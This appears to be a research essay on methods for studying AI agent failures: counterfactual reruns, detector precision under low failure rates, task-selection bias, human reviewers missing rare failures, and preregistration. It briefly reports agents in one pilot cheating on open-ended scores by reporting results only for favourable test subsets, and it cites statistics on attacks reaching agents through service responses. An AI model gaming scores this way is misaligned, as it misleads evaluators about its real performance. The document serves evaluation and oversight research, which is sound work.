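| Other tasks of the same type and length | Agent, category, rough size | Difficulty, wording, author, tools, grader |
| An altered version of a passed task | Instruction, criterion of success, agent | The failures reflect the researchers' choice of changes |

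### Rerunning with a different history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that none of these comparisons is enough to show that something earlier in the run caused the failure. They want researchers to freeze the run at a certain point, change only the history the agent sees, and let the agent continue. Researchers could repair an earlier error, insert one, replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment they cite, a model was 23–93 points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in the model's own reasoning.

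The frozen environment limits what such an experiment can show. If an agent's error deleted a file, a repaired history would describe a file that no longer exists. To measure the error's whole effect, the researchers would have to branch the run before the error. They also need a no-op replay, which changes nothing, to match the original run. In a test without a model, restored copies of an environment agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original in 9 or 20 of those states, depending on how often tools failed.

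Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how a plain count can mislead. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from a service. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the high share does not show that it is especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the routes.

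Few studies meet their demanding standard. They had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Comparing failures with successes takes far fewer resources, so it makes sense as a first screen to decide which explanations are worth testing with a rerun.

Another test is whether an error recurs on new tasks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) build at least three "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. They attribute the error to the agent rather than the task if it recurs on two-thirds of the siblings. This rules out some oddities of a single task as the cause, but showing that the trigger matters would also require siblings without it.

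The rule is also easy to meet, because an error counts even if it occurs only once in several attempts. With three attempts on each of three siblings, an error that occurs in 30% of attempts would meet the threshold 73% of the time.

### How balance flatters a detector

For a detector that warns of failed runs, *sensitivity* is the share of failures it catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successes it flags. Users care more about *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends heavily on the share of runs that fail. The table shows a detector that catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes.

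| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. A team that tests it on equal numbers of failures and successes will get the results in the first row, but if the agent fails 5% of the time in use, its users will get the results in the third.

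Naagarajan and Streif report this effect for their own detector, which compares a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision is 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% do. Both figures imply a sensitivity of about 63%. At that sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate, precision would be 86% on a balanced set and 98% on their test set, where 596 of 660 runs failed.

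A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the third row, a reviewer who reads the 135 flagged runs finds 40 of the 50 failures, whereas 135 runs picked at random would contain about seven. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review.

Balanced sets are still an efficient way to estimate sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The team should then calculate precision for the failure rate it expects in use. It should do the same for accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. In the example, F1 is 0.84 when half the runs fail and 0.43 when 5% do.

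### Bias from using only clear cases

The correction assumes that the failures and successes in the test are typical of their kind. They may not be if the team has kept only tasks that the agent always passes or always fails.

This problem also occurs in case-control studies of diagnostic tests, which recruit patients and healthy people separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Using such sick patients overstates a test's sensitivity, and using such healthy controls overstates how well it clears healthy people. Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs overestimated diagnostic performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one group.

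Shen and colleagues' pool of programming tasks illustrates how large the effect could be for agents. About 42% of the failed runs and 25% of the successful ones were on mixed tasks, so a test with only clear cases would omit them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures on always-failed tasks but 60% on mixed ones, and flags 5% of successes on always-passed tasks but 25% on mixed ones. Its sensitivity would be 90% and its false-alarm rate 5% on the clear cases, compared with 78% and 10% over the whole pool. If 5% of runs failed, its precision would be 49% using the clear-case rates and 29% using the whole-pool rates.

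Those detection rates are hypothetical, and the bias could go the other way. If some always-failed tasks are broken, their failed runs may contain good work, and a detector that correctly finds no errors in them will seem less sensitive than it is.

In medicine, the remedy is to draw both groups from one population of known size. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested this design on patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Averaged over 100 simulated samples, the estimates of diagnostic accuracy were about the same as those from using every patient, and the design could also estimate the probability of disease. For agents, this means running the whole candidate pool, recording how many runs passed and failed, and sampling at random from each group. Tasks with both passed and failed runs then contribute to both groups.

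Sometimes failures are too rare for this. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe using separate groups to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because so few children had the condition. They note that such a study can't estimate precision directly, and that researchers generally recommend it only for the first evaluation of a test. An early trial of a detector on clear cases is reasonable if it is also treated as a first evaluation and not used to estimate precision directly.

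### Baselines that don't read the run

A detector can also look good because failed runs differ from successful ones in some trivial way. Naagarajan and Streif compared several detectors on the 660 τ-bench runs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Language model as judge | 0.43 |
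| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Internal activations | 0.79 |

Counting steps beat both methods that used the content of the transcript. The activations clearly beat transcript length, but they beat the step count by only 0.07, and the two confidence intervals overlap. When the researchers removed the part of the activation score that transcript length could predict, the score's AUROC fell to 0.68. All these figures are also rather uncertain because there were only 64 successes.

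The problem is worse for methods that try to name the step where a run went wrong. On three of the τ-bench sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the label marked the point where it stopped. Only 66 of the 596 failures had a step that replays could confirm made success impossible. On such cases, the rule did little better than chance.

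Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule based only on position. To avoid choosing a rule that happens to suit the test, they select it on half the runs and score it on the other half. Some published systems easily beat rules of this kind. On one part of Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by several agents, the best system reached 52%, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

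If the failures come from tasks the agent always fails and the successes from tasks it always passes, a detector may also learn to recognise hard tasks rather than signs of failure in the run itself. A team can check for this by giving a simple classifier only the task description. If the classifier predicts failure nearly as well as the detector does, the team needs to compare runs of the same task that had different outcomes.

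### People looking for rare failures

The precision formula treats sensitivity as fixed, but people's sensitivity changes with how often they find something. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

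They also look less carefully. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who search for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Their false alarms fall along with their hits, so part of the change is that they are more reluctant to say a target is present. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so expertise doesn't remove it.

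A balanced set of runs could therefore make human oversight look better than it would be in practice. If the figures carried over, a reviewer checking 1,000 runs with ten failures would miss three of them, but we would expect fewer than one miss based on a test with equal numbers of failures and successes. The figures may not carry over, since reading a long trajectory is very different from glancing at an image. A study could test this by giving different groups of reviewers the same failures mixed with different numbers of successes.

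Ways to help people detect rare targets have been hard to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which neither forcing people to slow down nor having two people search together raised detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and they also increased false alarms. Planting known failures among the runs is therefore worth testing, but it may not help, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

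An automatic detector might help by raising the share of failures among the runs a reviewer reads. In the example with a 5% failure rate, 30% of the flagged runs are failures. But a reviewer who reads only flagged runs would never see the ten failures the detector missed, so the team would still need to sample some of the unflagged runs.

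## Which tasks the criteria leave out, and how to report the selection

Each of the three criteria makes a study's results easier to interpret but also excludes a certain kind of work. If people often ask agents to do that work, the selected tasks may be less representative of ordinary use.

### What each criterion removes

Checking the accepted answer favours short tasks with one definite result. A reviewer can easily confirm that a file has the right name, but two experts may disagree about whether a market analysis is good, and a task they can't agree on will probably be dropped. Limited time also favours short tasks, since a team can check many ten-minute tasks in the time it takes to check one that lasts a day.

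Automatic grading narrows the choice of tasks further. *Best Practice*, guidance published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that automation can push evaluators towards abilities a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about. It recommends treating the decision to automate as a separate step in the design.

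Requiring proof that a task can be solved excludes problems that nobody has solved yet, such as a bug that a project's developers have given up on. One way to keep open problems is to grade improvement over a known result. In *Automating ML for Science*, agents start from the best published model for a scientific problem and try to beat its score. Reviewers only had to confirm that they could reproduce the published result, not how much it could be improved. The largest improvement by any agent ranged from 1.1% on one benchmark to 64.4% on another.

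Open-ended scores are easy to game. In a pilot on 12 tasks, agents cheated on five, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data. The full study therefore hid the test data from the agents and used a separate agent to score their work.

Keeping only tasks that an agent reliably passes or reliably fails removes the ones on which it is unpredictable. This would have removed 78% of the business tasks in Li and colleagues' experiment. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), unpredictable failures are a greater problem for users than failures on a fixed set of tasks, because a team can plan around known weaknesses.

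Suppose two agents each pass 70% of their runs on 100 tasks. The first always passes 70 of the tasks and always fails the remaining 30, while the second has a 70% chance of passing each run of every task. If a study keeps only tasks with ten passes or ten failures in ten runs, it keeps all 100 tasks for the first agent, whose score stays at 70%, but only about three for the second, whose score rises to 100%.

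### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic grades with a fuller review of the same work. METR took 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects and gave them to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each request had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR chose requests for which the original developer had written tests, starting with the shortest. It also read every request to make sure an agent could fulfil it without private information, and built a working environment for each.

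The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and found that the project could not accept the code from any of them without substantial extra work, including four that had passed the tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do a task from scratch.

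Four passing runs is a very small sample. Even if half of all such passes were ready to use, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. METR estimated the repair times without asking the original developers. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. The model dates from early 2025 and ran in a basic scaffold, so the figures don't describe current agents.

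The study is better evidence about what the tests measured. Apart from faults in the main function, problems were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed, so passing the tests was little indication of whether the code was otherwise ready. METR adds that requests with many tests may be more clearly defined than most, in which case the agent might do worse on the requests METR left out.

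An intervention study with the same grader could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Telling the agent to write documentation might make its code much more useful without changing the pass rate. Telling it to stop as soon as the main function works might raise the pass rate but leave people with more to fix. To find such effects, reviewers would have to read a sample of passing runs from both arms without knowing which arm each came from.

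### Tasks that people choose themselves

A team can make its tasks more realistic by taking them from people's own work, but those people choose which tasks to submit. METR had this problem in a trial that began in August 2025 and measured how much time AI tools save experienced open-source developers. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

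METR (2026) reports that 30–50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks that participants expected AI to help with most. Some developers also didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them.

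METR's trial in early 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the earlier trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of its size. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have made developers less willing to work without AI.

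Random assignment can't correct for the missing tasks, because it only makes the two arms comparable on the tasks that developers submit. If AI saves 5% of the time on 80 tasks of equal length and 60% on another 20, the average saving is 16%. If developers withhold those 20 tasks from a trial, the measured saving will be 5%, however many developers take part.

The selection in METR's trial depended on how much people expected AI to help, while in a study of blind computer users it depended partly on whether the agent had succeeded before. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent that could operate desktop applications and recorded the 1,258 commands they issued over three weeks. The agent, based on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands. It did best when a command matched a visible control, such as one for changing a font, and worse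 when it had to search through menus or keep track of several requirements.

The commands came from everyday work, which makes them more realistic than most benchmark tasks. But in interviews, some participants said they had avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, and had sometimes given up on a type of task after repeated failures. For instance, some who had trouble with advanced formatting in Word didn't try similar tasks in the note-taking program OneNote. Kodandaram and colleagues therefore say that the success rates apply only to the tasks people chose to attempt.

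When people stop asking for what an agent can't do, its success rate rises even though the agent hasn't improved. Suppose a person needs help with 50 tasks that the agent passes 80% of the time and 50 that it passes 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%. If the person stops asking for help with half of the harder tasks, the rate rises to 60%, although the agent now completes 45 tasks instead of 50.

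This could also affect comparisons between models. Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models. The best of these, Claude Sonnet, completed 48.5%, which was 4 points below GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants had learned what to ask for by using GPT-5. If they stopped requesting things that GPT-5 did badly and Claude Sonnet did well, the recorded commands would favour GPT-5.

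METR is considering a fixed list of tasks for future trials, which would prevent participants from withholding tasks they dislike. The researchers would then decide what counts as typical work, so they would need to justify the list. METR is also considering assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks. This would reduce selection among tasks, but developers who don't want to work without AI would be even less likely to take part.

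### One selection from start to finish

Suppose a team collects 300 tasks that resemble its agent's normal work. It removes 45 because the accepted answer or the grader is wrong and can't be repaired, and another 30 because nobody has shown they can be solved. The team then runs the unchanged agent ten times on each of the remaining 225 tasks, groups them by the results, and draws 30 at random from each group. Finally, it measures the effect of an intervention with new runs in both arms.

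| Group | Tasks available | Tasks drawn | Share drawn | Effect in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliably passed | 90 | 30 | 33% | −10 |
| Reliably failed | 35 | 30 | 86% | +15 |
| Mixed | 100 | 30 | 30% | +5 |

The average over the 90 tasks in the study is +3.3 points, as in the earlier example with equal groups. But reliably failed tasks make up a third of the study and only 16% of the 225 available tasks, so this average gives too much weight to the group that gained most. Weighting each group by its size in the pool gives

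(90 × (−10) + 35 × 15 + 100 × 5) / 225 = +0.6 points.

A team that reported +3.3 as the expected gain in normal use would be off by a factor of six.

The weighted average is also uncertain. If the effect in each group has a standard error of 4 points, the 95% interval for the weighted average runs from −4.3 to +5.4, so the team can't tell whether the intervention would help or harm overall. It can be more confident about the gain on reliably failed tasks and the loss on reliably passed ones, because both are well outside the margin of error of about 8 points. If the team can recognise in advance which tasks the agent usually fails, it could use the intervention only on those.

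### What weighting can't repair

Weighting corrects for drawing too many or too few tasks from a group, but not for the 75 tasks that the team excluded, because they have no results to weight.

The team can still calculate how much the missing tasks could change the average effect. If the unchanged agent never passes the 30 tasks with no proof of solvability, the average effect over all 255 tasks with a sound answer and grader is +0.5 points if the intervention has no effect on those 30, and +12.3 points if it makes the agent pass them all.

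The team can't trust the grades on the other 45 tasks, so it doesn't know how well the unchanged agent does on them. In principle, the effect on these tasks could be anything from −100 to +100 points. The average over all 300 candidates could then be anywhere from −14.6 to +25.4. The true value is almost certainly much closer to zero, but only an assumption about the missing tasks can narrow the range.

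*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* uses such assumptions to estimate what METR's trial might have found without selection. It assigns effects to the missing tasks and developers and arrives at a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately uses values that favour large speedups to explore how much selection could matter, so the 20% is illustrative rather than a corrected result.

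Measuring the effect on excluded tasks would be better than assuming it. In the example, the team could run both arms on the 30 tasks with no proof of solvability. If the average effect on those tasks were +4 points, the average over 255 tasks would be +1.0, and readers could see that excluding the 30 had made little difference. Running the 45 tasks with the faulty graders would tell the team very little, but people could grade the results of a random sample of those tasks by hand.

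Removing faulty tasks can also change some results more than others. The Princeton researchers tested how well agents' stated confidence matched their success on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key will look overconfident. When the researchers excluded tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better on measures of how well they predicted their own success. Readers need both sets of results to see how much the exclusions mattered.

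### What a report should contain

*Automating ML for Science* explains well how its research problems were chosen. Its team began with 497 papers from one conference track and accepted ten benchmarks, rejecting 98%. The paper describes the four stages of selection and gives the results of each. It also explains that the rejected benchmarks didn't suit this kind of study, which isn't a judgement on their quality. The 98% rate applies to the selection of only half the final set, because the other ten benchmarks came from other conferences and journals.

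The table lists what a report on the invented study should contain, along with the closest advice in the Network's document. Details that the example left open, such as the cut-offs, are also invented.

| Item | In the example | Closest advice from the Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate pool | 300 tasks, with their sources and versions | State what the evaluation covers and what it leaves out |
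| Exclusions | 45 with a faulty answer or grader, 30 with no proof of solvability, and a reason for each task | Inspect items by hand where possible |
| Verification | Who solved each task, what they could see, and how often they agreed | Compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample |
| Sorting runs | Ten per task, with the dates, model, scaffold and settings | Run several trials per item; record the model version, provider, code version and settings |
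| Cut-offs | Nine or ten passes for "passed", none or one for "failed" | Check that the range of difficulty suits the purpose |
| Sampling | 30 of 90, 30 of 35 and 30 of 100, at random | Explain how items were divided between tuning and final testing |
| Results by group | −10, +15 and +5 points, with intervals | Measure separate components of an ability separately |
| Doubtful tasks | +0.6 points without the 30 unproven tasks, +1.0 with them | None |

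The Network's advice is weakest on the choice of individual tasks. The Network doesn't ask evaluators to report how many tasks they excluded and why, or to show how the exclusions changed the result. This is partly because the document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It formally leaves out testing agents, building new tests and interpreting results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

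The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes agents in its draft guidance, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the first public draft, from January 2026, and describes the draft's practices as preliminary. These practices cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

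The Princeton University comment quotes the draft's recommendation to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", meaning averages and results for each task. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers support both practices and want reports to show how much the results for each task vary between runs.

Results for each task would make several items in the table easier to check. Readers could remove one of the 90 tasks if they think it is broken, or change the weights if they think mixed tasks are more common in practice, and then recalculate the average. They still couldn't add tasks the team never ran, so they need the list of exclusions even when a team publishes all its results.

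### Fixing the rules before the intervention runs

The team in the example could choose from several results, including a 15-point gain on reliably failed tasks and averages of +3.3 and +0.6. If it chooses its main result after seeing them all, it will be tempted to pick the most impressive. Even an intervention with no effect has a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result when a team tests three groups separately at the 5% level.

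Excluding tasks after seeing the results is harder to notice and can distort the results more. Suppose the 10-point loss on reliably passed tasks comes from three failures among 30 tasks, with one run each. The team examines the three failed tasks, judges two to be ambiguous, and removes them. The loss shrinks to 3.6 points, or one failure among 28 tasks, and the weighted average rises from +0.6 to +3.1. Even if both tasks were ambiguous, the team didn't check the 27 passed tasks for ambiguity, so it removed faulty tasks only where they counted against the intervention.

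The team can avoid this by having reviewers check every task in the study, or a random sample, without knowing the results or which arm they came from. If that isn't possible, the team should base the main result on the planned set and report the smaller set separately.

The Network calls *preregistration* best practice, meaning that researchers document, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. For the choice of tasks, the plan should state the pool, the permitted reasons for exclusion, the number of sorting runs, the cut-offs, the sampling rule, which average is the main result, and what researchers will do about broken tasks found later.

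Before the sorting runs, the team in the example could not have known that the agent would reliably fail only 35 tasks. A selection rule can allow for this, for example by drawing the same number of tasks from each group, up to 30. The team could also set the sample size after sorting the tasks, as long as it does so before running the intervention.

Some of the most useful findings in a study of failures are unexpected, and a plan shouldn't stop researchers from pursuing them. They can report such findings as exploratory and test them on new tasks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which covers experiments on getting better performance from a model, recommends choosing the baseline and type of analysis and running a pilot. It also has researchers share negative results within the institute so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

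The plan should also set aside tasks for developing the intervention. The Network recommends separate tasks for tuning and for the final test, typically 70–80% for tuning and the rest for the test, and describes mixing the two as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In the example, the study leaves 135 tasks for development, but the agent reliably fails only five of them. If the intervention is meant to help with failures, five tasks are probably too few to develop it on. Drawing 20 reliably failed tasks for the final test instead of 30 would leave 15 for development. It would raise the standard error for that group from 4 to about 4.9 points, still small enough to detect a 15-point gain.
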